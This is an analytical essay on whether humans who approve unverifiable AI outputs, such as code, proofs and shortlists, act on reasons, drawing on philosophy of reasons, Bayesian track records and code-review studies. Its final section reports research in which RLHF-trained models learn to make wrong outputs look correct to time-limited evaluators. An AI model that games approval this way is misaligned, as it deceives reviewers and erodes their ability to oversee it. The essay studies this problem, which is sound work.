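# Whether people who approve AI outputs they cannot verify act on reasons

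## What it means to approve an output one cannot check, and to act on a reason

Many organisations ask a person to approve work drafted by an AI system before anyone relies on it. The work may be a change to a computer program, a diagnosis, a mathematical proof or a shortlist of job applicants. Often the output is unverifiable, which here means that the approver cannot establish its correctness with the time, skill and information she has when deciding. People approve such outputs every day, and it is not obvious what they are responding to. It might be the quality of the output, the reliability of the system that produced it, or something unrelated to either, such as a long queue.

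Suppose an engineer at an online payments company has twenty minutes to approve or hold back a 4,000-line change to the code that charges and refunds customers. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software with little supervision, wrote the change. The engineer is competent and could work through all of it in a week, but to read it in twenty minutes she would have to read more than three lines a second. She has the code, a clear summary written by the agent, a test report with no failures, and a log of the agent's earlier work that records the agent as right in 95% of similar cases. She skims the code, reads the summary and approves the change.

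Her change is unusually large, but the pressure on her is common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting it.) The median pull request there was still 61 lines long in April 2026, but pull request volume had tripled while the pool of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups at the company.

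About half of the pull requests in He and colleagues' data got a human approval with no written comment. Such an approval is hard to interpret, because an engineer who read every line and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who read none of them.

### Four ways an output can be unverifiable

The engineer cannot check the code because she lacks time. She has the skill and the code, and whether a refund reaches the right account is a matter of fact, so a few more days would solve the problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect this kind of unverifiability to arrive first in AI laboratories, where the volume of output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. Twenty changes of 200 lines each in an afternoon can create the same problem as one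 change of 4,000 lines. Developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) that the volume and size of AI-assisted pull requests add to a burden that can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review.

An approver can also have enough time but too little skill. Suppose a journal editor who trained as a statistician has to accept or reject an AI-written proof in algebraic geometry. Every step is written out, but even a free month would not help her much. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem and 59.1% the answer to a complex one. These are self-assessments, so the true shares could be lower. Tools extend what people can check, but as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out, the person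 must then operate the tool correctly, interpret its results and trust its implementation. If the editor runs the proof through software that checks formal proofs step by step, she no longer has to follow the argument herself, but she still needs some geometry to tell whether the formal statement it checked is the theorem claimed.

In other cases the approver lacks data. A physician reviews a diagnosis that an AI system has drawn from a scan, and the blood test that would decide between two diseases is in another hospital's files. She could read the result in seconds if she had it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts this sort of limit in exact terms, though for models and not for the people who approve their work. Let X be the input that the system sees and Y the correct output. H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before one sees anything, and I(X;Y)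 measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The "reliability ceiling" R is the share that the input can settle:

R = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

No model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size, because no amount of processing adds information about Y that the input lacked. Majumdar then splits the shortfall in two:

1 − R = resolvable gap + subjective gap

More information would close the resolvable gap. For example, another test might settle a diagnosis. The subjective gap cannot be closed, because the correct output depends on things with no fixed value, such as a poetry reader's taste.

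The same reasoning applies to the physician if she sees only what the system saw. She cannot learn from its diagnosis what the missing blood test would have shown, since the system never had the result either. To do better, she needs information the system lacked. The formula does not, however, include time or skill. Majumdar classes code with a complete specification as "fully verifiable" because the specification fixes what counts as correct. The engineer's 4,000 lines could belong to that class, and she still could not verify them in twenty minutes. Majumdar is classifying tasks, whereas unverifiability as defined above depends on who is approving the output and what she has available.

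Finally, there may be no fact that would settle the matter, even later. Suppose a recruiter approves a shortlist of ten names that an AI system has picked from 300 applicants. The firm will learn something about those ten but nothing about the rest. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) has the same difficulty in its data on résumé screening, where the researchers could observe an applicant's quality only if the firm had interviewed that applicant. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) allows for two versions of it. The outcome may exist for everybody but stay hidden for those the decision-maker turned down, or it may exist only once someone is accepted and be undefined for everyone else.

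In the hidden version, the recruiter is in the physician's position, except that nobody will ever send her the missing file. In the undefined version there is no file, because the rejected applicant never did the job, well or badly. One can still ask how he would have done, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the parallel question of what would have happened if a judge had not detained a particular person. Nobody can answer that from the data without further assumptions. Philosophers have long disputed whether such questions have true answers that nobody can reach or no answers at all, but either way, no later event will show the recruiter that she was right.

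The kinds can overlap, and they differ in what an organisation can do about them. It can allow more time for checking, hire people with the needed skills and obtain missing data. But where no fact settles the matter, no added resource would help. The system's record also becomes doubtful, because "right in 95% of similar cases" presupposes that somebody found out which cases were right.

### Reasons for approving

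Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting in a certain way (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). The fact that the change handles refunds correctly is a normative reason to approve it, but other facts can outweigh it, such as the fact that the same change exposes card numbers. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone in fact acts. One fact can be both. In an example from Alvarez (2008), a person's need for iron is a reason for her to eat more spinach, and it may also be her reason for eating it.

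A consideration can move someone to act without favouring the act. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the consideration that moves him does not favour killing her. An engineer who approves a change because the security team has already read it is in a similar position if the team never opened it. The encyclopedia also distinguishes reasons that only explain an action. Othello's belief that Desdemona is unfaithful explains the murder, but when he deliberates, he thinks about her supposed infidelity rather than his belief in it.

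Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts. Suppose the change contains an error that will send one refund in a thousand to the wrong account, and nobody could find it in twenty minutes. On this view the error counts against approving, which is awkward because the engineer cannot take it into account. Perspectivists reply that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if it lies within her epistemic perspective, roughly if she knows it or is in a position to know it. For them, what she ought to do depends only on the facts within her reach, many of them about the agent, and not on the hidden merits and faults of an unverifiable output. It is simpler to use the word "reason" for facts, known or unknown, and to ask separately what someone who is ignorant of them can reasonably do. The disagreement still arises, though, whenever a careful approver lets through a fault that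 she could not have found.

Some normative reasons for approving an output are first-order reasons, which concern the output itself. For example, the code handles refunds correctly or charges each customer once. Others are source-based reasons, which concern where the output came from. For example, the agent has been right in 95% of similar cases. This track record bears on whether the code is correct, but the engineer could know it without opening the file. The distinction is not always sharp. A clean test report is a first-order reason because it concerns the code, but if the agent also wrote the tests, the report's value depends largely on the agent.

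Engineers at Meta have built source-based reasons into an automatic procedure. Their system, RADAR, approves some low-risk changes with no human reviewer. Many of these come from "runbooks", stored prompts that direct an AI agent to make one type of change again and again. To qualify, a runbook needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents, few changes that somebody later had to undo and few that human reviewers rejected. Adams and colleagues note what follows: two runbooks may make identical changes to code, and RADAR will block one and let the other proceed because the first has a history of reversals. No first-order reason could separate the two, since the code is the same. (RADAR examines the content of these changes as well, so the record is only one of its tests.)

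Bodkin and colleagues would give little weight to an approval that rests on the source alone, since they hold that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They propose that independent auditors at AI laboratories question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must explain it without AI assistance, and that development of the work stops if they cannot. An approver who understands nothing of the output has no first-order reason in view, but she may still have a reason to approve it, because a good record also favours approval and she may know of that record. The argument therefore needs the further premise that source-based reasons cannot support an approval of the relevant sort. This premise is plausible in the case that concerns Bodkin and colleagues, who start from a call by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself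 without explicit human approval. If the purpose of the approval is to check the system, a person who approves because the system is usually right adds nothing to its record. The premise may not hold for a payments company, which may want something more modest from its engineer's approval.

### Acting in line with a reason, and acting on it

Now suppose that the change is flawless, but the engineer approves it because she wants to go home. The code handles refunds correctly, which is a reason to approve it, but that fact plays no part in her decision. She would have approved the change even if the agent's code charged every customer twice. She acts in line with the reason without acting on it, and her approval is right by luck.

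The encyclopedia's example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but not the reason she acts on. Luck can also play a part when the motive is respectable. Someone sees that a clock reads five and leaves for an appointment. It is five, but the clock stopped long ago. On one influential view, this person is not guided by the fact that it is five, because he does not know it. Others think a person can act in light of a fact without knowing it. The engineer could be in the same position if the clean test report on her screen belonged to last week's version of the code and the change happened to be fine. She would be trying to respond to the merits of the change but failing to do so.

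Results alone therefore reveal little about why people approve outputs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes as human review decreased. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in the quality of merged code, although the researchers warn that the measure misses many defects. It is not evidence that reviewers were responding to quality, because if the agents wrote good code, approvals would have turned out well regardless of why reviewers gave them.

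### What the approver might be acting on

The engineer may act at least partly on the merits of the output. She might spend her twenty minutes reading the 150 lines that issue refunds, find them correct, and approve the output on that basis. For those lines she has a first-order reason and acts on it. For the other 3,850 she is extrapolating, and the extrapolation is only as good as her grounds for thinking that they resemble the lines she read.

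Or she may act on the reliability of the source, approving the change because the agent has a good record with changes like this one. This is deference, which means accepting a claim or recommendation because of who or what gave it. Whether someone who defers can still be acting on the merits is an open question. Philosophers discuss the case of Nate, who loves surprise parties, but only if they surprise him. A friend who knows that a party is waiting tells him only that there is a very good reason to go home, and he goes. Some hold that the party itself motivates Nate, through the friend's advice. If they are right, an engineer who follows a reliable agent might be acting indirectly on the quality of the code.

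People sometimes call this sort of reliance "passing the buck", a phrase with three meanings that are easy to confuse. In the theory of value, the buck-passing account holds that a thing's goodness gives no reason beyond those given by the features that make it good. In the theory of knowledge, a person passes the buck when she responds to a challenge to a belief by referring the challenger to whoever told her. In everyday speech, the phrase means shifting the blame for an outcome onto somebody else.

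She may also be approving because thirty more changes are waiting, or because her manager has told her that the release ships today. Neither bears on whether the code is correct. The manager's instruction can be a good reason to approve, since employees generally have some reason to do what their managers ask, but it is not a reason to think that refunds will work. A company that measures its progress in merged pull requests, as the one in He and colleagues' study did, gives its engineers reasons like these every day. If the agent's fluent summary put her at ease, by contrast, she probably did not count its style in the code's favour, and she would not mention it if a colleague asked why she approved. The style would then explain her approval without being her motivating reason, which makes its influence harder for her to notice and correct.

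Most real approvals are probably mixtures, which can take several forms. The encyclopedia describes someone who hoovers early in the morning. Her reason may have two parts that work only together: the house needs hoovering today, and she will have no time later. She may have two separate reasons, the lack of time later and the pleasure of annoying an inconsiderate neighbour. Or she may recognise both and act on only one. The engineer's record, sample and queue could combine in any of these ways. She might have approved on the record alone, or only because the 150 lines also looked right, or she might have had both in mind but approved because of the queue. Her own account may not settle which. To find out, someone would have to vary the code, the record or the length of the queue and see whether she still approved.

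## Whether a recommendation is itself a reason

At the end of the summary that the payments engineer read, the agent wrote that the change is good and she should merge it. If a colleague asks why she approved it, she may well point to this recommendation. But it is not obvious that the recommendation gives her a reason to merge. Perhaps the reasons all lie in the code, in how it handles refunds and charges, and the recommendation only lets her know that they exist. Philosophers have had a similar argument about goodness, which is a useful place to start because the agent's recommendation is a claim that something is good.

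### Whether goodness adds a reason

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, defended the buck-passing account of value in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The account makes a negative claim, that goodness adds no reason of its own, and a positive claim, that to be good is to have other features that give reasons. For example, if a holiday resort is pleasant, its pleasantness is a reason to go there. On Scanlon's account, the resort's goodness is not a further reason to go, since to call the resort good is to say that it has other features, such as its pleasantness, that give people reasons to visit it or recommend it.

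The main argument for the negative claim is that counting goodness as a reason leads to double counting. Suppose the engineer lists three merits of the change: refunds reach the right account, the code charges each customer once, and it runs faster than the old version. She gives each a weight of 2, for a total of 6. Against merging, she gives a weight of 7 to the fact that the release would take payments offline for an hour, so she should hold the change back. If she then added "the change is good" as a fourth merit with a weight of 2, the total would rise to 8 and she would merge, although she had learned nothing new about the code. This shows only that goodness adds no weight. Someone could still call it a reason if all its weight comes from the other three.

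The best-known objection is to the positive claim. It involves an imaginary demon who will torture anyone who does not admire him. If being good is having features that give reasons for responses such as admiration, then the demon is good, because his threat gives everyone a strong reason to admire him. Buck-passers usually reply that this is the wrong kind of reason. The threat is a reason to want to admire the demon, or to try to, but it does not show that he merits admiration. Critics then ask them to explain "merits" without appealing to goodness, which is hard. Only the negative claim matters for recommendations, however, and it could survive even if buck-passers cannot give that explanation.

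### From "this is good" to "the agent recommends it"

The argument may seem to extend to recommendations. The correct handling of refunds is a reason to merge the change. Calling the change good sums up features like this one without adding another reason. The agent's recommendation is a report that the change is good. If goodness adds no reason, a report of goodness can hardly add one, so on this argument the recommendation gives the engineer no reason to merge beyond those the code supplies.

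This seems right if she already knows about the features. Suppose she has spent a week on the code and found that it works. If she then counted the recommendation as a further point in favour of merging, she would be counting the refunds twice, once because she had checked them and once because the agent had reported on them. The recommendation might still be useful to her, since she could have misread the code and a reliable agent's agreement makes that less likely. But this is a reason to trust her reading, not another merit of the change.

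In twenty minutes, she does not learn which features make the change good, so the last step of the argument fails. A good change must have those features, but an agent can recommend a change that lacks them, and this one sometimes does. The recommendation is therefore a separate fact from the change's merits, and she can learn something from it. Leaving goodness off the list makes sense when the list already contains the features that goodness sums up, but hers contains almost none of them.

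Babushkina describes a purer case in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. Someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal that she cannot see. She will take it home as a pet if it is a dog, but it may be a wolf, and all she has to go on is the output of an AI classifier, which gives a percentage for its being a dog. The output matters to her decision, but it would be strange to list it among the merits of adopting the animal, since the animal's being a dog is what would make the adoption a good idea. Philosophers disagree about whether the output is a reason to adopt or only a reason to believe that there is a reason to adopt.

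### Broome and the cabbage book

In *Reasons* (2004), John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, defines a reason as something that explains why a person ought to do something. He treats "ought" and "explain" as more basic concepts than "reason". *Weighing Explanations*, by Kearns and Star, sets out his later version, which distinguishes two kinds of reason. A "pro toto" reason is an explanation of why someone ought to do a thing. If you ought to visit Mr Reed because he is the best dentist around, that fact about him is a pro toto reason to visit him. A "pro tanto" reason has a weight, and other reasons can outweigh it. Broome compares it to an object in one pan of a balance. If you promised to bring wine to a party, and buying it will take some money and trouble, the promise is in one pan and the money and trouble are in the other. You ought to bring the wine because the promise is heavier.

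Suppose one reads in a reliable book that one ought to eat cabbage. The advice is evidence that one ought to eat it, but Broome denies that it is a reason to, because it does not explain why one ought to. The explanation might be that cabbage is good for the digestion, which would be true even if nobody had written the book. Broome says the advice would not be a reason even if it were conclusive evidence.

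Many people share Broome's intuition. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star, his main opponents on this point, admit that their audiences tend to side with him. People readily agree that the fact that a minister took a bribe is a reason for him to resign, but they often deny that a reliable newspaper's claim that he ought to resign is another. Broome's general theory is more controversial. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Weighing and Reasoning*, a volume of essays on his work, objects that the theory inverts the natural order, on which a fact explains what someone ought to do because it is a reason. One could accept that criticism and still think Broome is right about the cabbage example.

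### Reasons as evidence

The rival view is simple to state. According to Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence*:

A fact F is a reason for a person A to φ if and only if F is evidence that A ought to φ.

Here φ can be any action or belief. In one of their examples, a man finds his friend John with a foot trapped under the wheel of a car. John's pain is a reason to help him, and it is also evidence that the man ought to help him. The man has also promised to meet somebody else in two minutes, which is a weaker reason to leave and weaker evidence that he ought to leave. Kearns and Star explain the strength of both in terms of probability. Roughly, F is evidence that A ought to φ when

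Pr(A ought to φ | F) > Pr(A ought to φ),

that is, when F makes it more probable that A ought to φ, and the more probable F makes it, the stronger the reason.

This view is attractive partly because it explains what the weight of a reason is, whereas Broome relies on the comparison with a balance. It also fits how people deliberate. They usually work out what they ought to do by considering reasons, and Kearns and Star think it would be a miracle for this to work reliably if reasons were not evidence. Star adds in *Reasoning with Reasons* that ordinary conscientious people do not know the fundamental facts that make actions right, so they have to rely on evidence. The engineer has a more ordinary version of this problem, since she does not know whether the refunds work.

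The view can treat both the working refunds and the agent's recommendation as reasons to merge without bringing back double counting. Kearns and Star hold that two reasons combine into a stronger one only if it is more probable that one ought to act given both than given either alone. If the engineer has already established that the change is sound, the recommendation does not raise that probability, so the case for merging is no stronger.

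In his *Reply to Southwood, Kearns and Star, and Cullity* (2008), Broome raises three objections to an earlier paper by Kearns and Star. The first develops the cabbage case. Kearns and Star had suggested that the advice in the book might be part of the explanation of why one ought to eat cabbage. Broome asks them to imagine that it is not, and thinks the advice would then still be evidence but not a reason. In *Weighing Reasons* (2013), Kearns and Star reply that they never required every reason to be part of such an explanation. They add that advice might help to make an action right precisely by being good evidence for it, in which case Broome's situation is impossible. They also argue that some fact about welfare presumably provides the ultimate explanation of why one ought to eat cabbage, so if only ultimate explanations counted, the benefit to one's digestion would not be a reason either.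 Logins has a good answer to this in *The Evidence View* (2022). People do mention digestion when they explain why one ought to eat cabbage, whereas the advice in the book does not seem to explain it at any level.

Broome's second objection is that Kearns and Star "confuse epistemology with the determination of facts". He argues that weighing evidence is a way of finding out what one ought to do, while the weight of reasons determines what one ought to do whether or not anybody finds out. They reply that he is comparing an activity with a quantity. People also weigh reasons, and evidence also has its strength whether or not anyone weighs it. This is fair, but the two sides still disagree about whether reasons determine what one ought to do or only indicate it. Kearns and Star say that Broome assumes his own account, and he could say much the same about them.

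Kearns and Star consider the third objection by far the most powerful. In Broome's example, Professor Brassica writes in a book that everyone ought to eat cabbage, and Professor Arnica writes in another that Brassica's experimental methods are flawed. Arnica's claim weakens the evidence that one ought to eat cabbage, but it isn't evidence that one ought *not* to eat it. Broome concludes that weighing evidence differs from weighing reasons, because one weighs reasons for eating cabbage against reasons for not eating it. The passage Kearns and Star quote puts this in terms of what determines whether one ought to eat cabbage. They restate it in terms of what people weigh against each other, so that it no longer assumes Broome's theory, and they accept that it keeps its force.

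Kearns and Star answer that something can weigh against a reason for an action without being a reason against the action. Stephen is in pain and Daniel has painkillers, but Stephen is indifferent to his pain. His indifference weakens Daniel's reason to give him the painkillers without being a reason to withhold them. Similarly, if a colleague tells the engineer that the agent's tests never ran the refund code, the clean test report counts for less, even though the gap in testing is not a fault in the change. Kearns and Star seem to be right about such cases, and Broome could accept them without giving up his view of the cabbage.

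Other critics have tried to show more directly that evidence can fail to be a reason. One might argue that a guru's advice can at best indicate that something else is a reason. Littlejohn, in *Do Reasons and Evidence Share the Same Residence?*, finds this unconvincing as it stands, because one fact could both indicate that an action is right and help to make it right. A successful counterexample needs a fact that is clearly evidence but clearly not a reason.

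Logins discusses several candidates, including one from John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor. Kearns and Star had suggested that people hesitate to call a newspaper report a reason only because newspapers can be wrong. Hawthorne and Magidor therefore describe a hermit on the other side of the world who *knows* that a certain apple is poisonous. Nobody can know something false, so his knowledge guarantees that the apple is poisonous, yet it still sounds wrong to call this knowledge a reason not to eat it. Kearns and Star could reply that it is a reason but an odd thing to mention, since they think that intuitions about what is *not* a reason often mislead.

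An example from Eva Schmidt is harder to explain away. A student named Henry wakes with such a bad hangover that he has forgotten his biology exam. He finds a note from his father telling him to study for it. He concludes that he ought to study, and infers from this that he ought to do his best in the exam, since that would best explain why he ought to study. The fact that he ought to study is therefore evidence that he ought to do his best, but it is not a reason to do his best. He ought to study because he ought to do well, not the other way round. Likewise, if the engineer finds that she ought to email customers on Monday about faster refunds, she has evidence that she ought to merge the change today. But this is not a reason to merge it, since she ought to send the email only because of the change. A consequence can therefore be evidence for what grounds it, but apparently it cannot be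 a reason for it.

John Brunero's counterexample is closer to what reviewers say. If I have promised to do something, the fact that there is no reason *not* to do it makes it more likely that I ought to. But the promise seems to be the real reason, and this fact only means that nothing counts against keeping it. Kearns and Star point out that people give such answers ("Why climb over that hill? There's no reason not to"), and they conclude that these facts can be reasons. Many reviewers would similarly say that they approved a change because they saw no reason to hold it back, but if Brunero is right, this is not yet a reason to merge it.

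These examples cast doubt on whether *all* evidence of what one ought to do is a reason to do it. A recommendation could still be a reason if it helps explain why the engineer ought to do something, as well as being evidence that they ought to.

### What changes for the engineer

On Broome's view, the engineer's reasons to merge are facts such as that the code handles refunds correctly. The recommendation gives her a reason to believe that there are reasons to merge. On Kearns and Star's view, the recommendation is itself a reason to merge.

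The views differ most visibly when the change is faulty. If the refunds do not work, then for Broome the reason she thought she had for merging does not exist, although she may have been sensible to believe in it. For Kearns and Star, she did have a reason. Their example is a normally reliable telephone book that gives the wrong number for John, where the entry is still evidence of his number. They would add that the fault was a reason against merging, though not one that she had, just as a hidden bomb is a reason to leave a building even for someone who does not know about it.

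None of this seems to alter what she should do. Let p be the probability that the change is sound, given everything she knows. Let b be the benefit of merging a sound change and c the cost of merging a faulty one, both measured against holding the change back. Merging is worthwhile on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c.

If the agent's record justifies setting p at 0.95, she should merge as long as the harm from a fault would be less than 19 times the benefit. Broome can describe p as the probability that the first-order reasons exist, and Kearns and Star can say that the recommendation is a reason because it raises p. Both accounts use the same value of p and lead to the same decision.

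Suppose a fault would do 100 times as much harm as a working change would do good. She should then hold the change back, even though merging it would probably turn out best. If "ought" refers to what would in fact turn out best, then it is 95% likely that she ought to merge, and simply comparing the evidence on each side favours the wrong decision. Kearns and Star can avoid this by taking "ought" to refer to what is best given the probabilities. Broome understands the central "ought" in this way, and he thinks the probabilities depend largely on evidence.

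But then the recommendation, by raising p, helps to explain why she ought to merge when faults do little harm. Kearns and Star argue more generally that Broome cannot easily say that evidence helps to explain what people ought to do and also deny that such evidence is ever a reason. He might reply that the probability explains what she ought to do, and the recommendation only explains the probability. This reply fits awkwardly with his own example of a wet carpet, which he allows we can explain by last night's rain, the leaking roof or the slate that Joanne broke some time ago. If the broken slate can explain the wet carpet by causing the leak, the recommendation can presumably explain what the engineer ought to do by raising the probability. So for the kind of "ought" that guides her decision, the two views nearly agree that she has a reason to merge.

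Littlejohn describes a case that might seem to pull them apart again. Agnes manages the lights in a building with a million rooms. For each room, she has strong evidence that she ought to light it, but a guru tells her that there is exactly one room that she ought not to light, and he dies before naming it. If her reasons are limited to what she knows, and their strength settles what she ought to do, then she ought to light each room and ought not to light them all. Littlejohn suspects that something outside her knowledge must help to settle the matter, though he does not think the argument is decisive. (Star can also reply that reasons need not be limited in this way.)

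The engineer's queue has the same structure. If each of a hundred changes has a 95% chance of being sound, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. She has strong evidence for merging each one and nearly conclusive evidence that at least one is faulty. The inequality still determines her best policy. If faults do little enough harm, she should merge all hundred and expect to repair about five, because she cannot tell which ones are faulty. She can act sensibly without solving the puzzle, which is about how to use the word "ought".

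The two views still differ in how they describe the engineer's approval. Kearns and Star argue that if evidence were not a reason, a person could know what she ought to do without knowing any reason to do it, and they find this unattractive. But this seems to be an accurate description of someone who approves unverifiable output. The engineer may know that she ought to merge the change without being able to name anything about the code that counts in its favour. Broome's view captures this better, because it implies that she is responding to reasons for a belief about the change and that her decision to merge follows from that belief. On Kearns and Star's view, she is responding to a reason to merge, and one has to add that this reason is source-based.

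Both descriptions assume that the recommendation is evidence, but it may not be. If the agent recommends every change it writes, sound or faulty, its recommendation does not make this one more likely to be sound. The last sentence of the summary would then give the engineer no reason to merge and no new reason to believe that the refunds work, so she would be relying entirely on the agent's record.

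## What a track record supports

According to the engineer's log, the agent was right in 95% of similar cases. Whether she can conclude that the change in front of her has a 95% chance of being sound depends on which cases count as similar and how anyone found out that the agent was right about them.

### How reliability becomes evidence

A recommendation is evidence that a change is sound if the agent is more likely to recommend a sound change than a faulty one. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

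LR = Pr(recommended | sound) / Pr(recommended | faulty)

Suppose the agent recommends 95% of sound changes and 5% of faulty ones. By Bayes' theorem, its recommendation multiplies the odds that a change is sound by the ratio of these two rates, which is 19. If half of all changes are sound, the odds rise from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 0.95. If only one change in ten is sound, they rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of about 0.68. The agent gives the right verdict 95% of the time in both cases, but its recommendation is much safer to follow in the first.

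If the agent recommends everything it writes, the ratio is 1, and the 95% in the log is the share of its changes that were sound. That share still gives the engineer odds of 19 to 1 that a new change is sound before she opens the file.

The same reasoning applies to the clean test report. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, gives a formula for the chance that a solution is wrong although it passed an imperfect check. Let α be the probability that the model's solution is correct and ε the probability that a wrong solution passes. If every correct solution passes, then

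Pr(wrong | passed) = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If a wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing (ε = 0.05), about 1% of passing solutions are wrong when the model usually succeeds (α = 0.8), but 31% are wrong when it usually fails (α = 0.1). Human experts who re-marked passing solutions found more wrong ones on problems that had taken the model many attempts. So if the agent rewrote the payments code forty times before it passed the tests, the pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass on the first attempt would be.

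### Which cases count as similar

Suppose the log covers 1,000 changes, 900 short and 100 long, and the agent was right about 882 of the short ones and 68 of the long ones. Its accuracy is 95% overall, but 98% on short changes and 68% on long ones. The engineer's change is 4,000 lines long, so the 68% figure seems more relevant. At that accuracy, merging is worthwhile only if a fault would do less than about twice as much harm as a sound change would do good, whereas at 95% the limit would be 19 times as much.

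She could go further and count only long changes that touch refunds. But there may be just four of those, and she could learn very little from three successes out of four. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. Common advice is to use the narrowest class that still contains enough cases, but this leaves open how many are enough. At the usual 95% confidence level, a record of 19 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 950 successes in 1,000, the range narrows to between 93% and 96%.

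Even a large and well-chosen class of past changes only supports a claim about a change picked from it at random. The engineer is looking at a particular change, and she may know something that sets it apart. For example, the agent may have noted in its summary that it had to guess how the company rounds refunds in foreign currencies. If she knows nothing like this, the average for the class is the best figure she has.

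She also has to assume that the agent hasn't changed since it built the record, though its supplier may have replaced the underlying model last week. Meta's engineers partly deal with this by looking only at a runbook's previous 60 days, but a short window contains fewer cases. A runbook that made 30 changes in that time without an incident could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%.

### Who marked the earlier cases

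To compile a track record, somebody has to know which earlier outputs were right. If those outputs were as hard to check as this one, the people who approved them were in no better position than the engineer is now. The log may count a change as right just because a reviewer approved it and nobody later reversed it. Assessing how reliable those reviewers were would require a record of their own judgements, which again requires cases whose correct answers somebody knows.

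Approval can be a very poor proxy for correctness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from an AI system that was right half the time. In the condition with the least misplaced trust, where participants saw points for and against each answer, they judged 57.3% of the answers to be correct, and 40.9% of those were wrong. Their approval therefore raised the probability that an answer was right from 0.50 to only 0.59, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

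One way to stop the regress is to wait for later outcomes. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a layperson who cannot check an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain date, but can look at the sky that day. This works if the outcome arrives in time, someone notices it and someone traces it back to the right output. Refunds are a mixed case, since customers who receive too little will complain and customers who receive too much may not. Outcomes are also missing for anything the approver turned down, such as the recruiter's rejected applicants.

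Another way is to pay experts to check some outputs without a time limit. This suits the engineer's problem well, because a colleague with a free week could determine whether the code works. It does not help where no fact would settle the question. It also assumes that the experts are right and that the cases they check resemble the ones they don't, so a company would want to choose the cases at random.

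Finally, one can test the system on easier cases with known answers and assume that its success carries over to harder ones. Much research on supervising AI relies on this assumption. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematical problems because they could check the final answers, and they warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective tasks. Success on easy cases is also weak evidence about hard ones because, as the formula above implies, a larger share of the solutions that pass the same check are wrong when the problem is harder.

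Each of these methods replaces the missing answers with a different assumption, so a record that holds up under all three is better supported than one that depends on a single method.

### What happens when developers train for approval

So far the agent's faults have had no tendency to hide. That changes if its developers train it to produce outputs that people approve. Suppose that 80% of an agent's changes are good, and that 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones look good to a reviewer with twenty minutes. Of 1,000 changes, 760 good ones and 40 bad ones look good, so

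Pr(good | looks good) = 760 / (760 + 40) = 0.95.

Now suppose that training on reviewers' approval teaches the agent to make its bad changes look better, so that 90% of them look good. Nothing else changes. There are now 180 bad changes that look good, and

Pr(good | looks good) = 760 / (760 + 180) ≈ 0.81.

This is barely above the 80% she could have assumed without looking. The likelihood ratio of a good appearance has fallen from 4.75 to about 1.06, so she learns almost nothing from her twenty minutes of reading. If reviewers approve whatever looks good, the approval rate has risen from 80% to 94%. A log that counts approved changes as right would show a large improvement, even though the quality of the agent's work hasn't changed.

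Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small models that are now several generations old. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually involves training a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then training the main model to score highly with it. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model in this task for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. For 250 questions per task, they compared evaluators' verdicts before and after the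 model's training with answers from people who had no time limit, in the reading task, and with results from the benchmark's full set of tests, in the programming task.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
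| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier, but those programs were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but its structure was clear enough that an evaluator could easily find the error. These changes are smaller than the one in the worked example. With the programming figures in place of 20% and 90%, the probability that a good-looking change is good would fall from 0.93 to 0.89.

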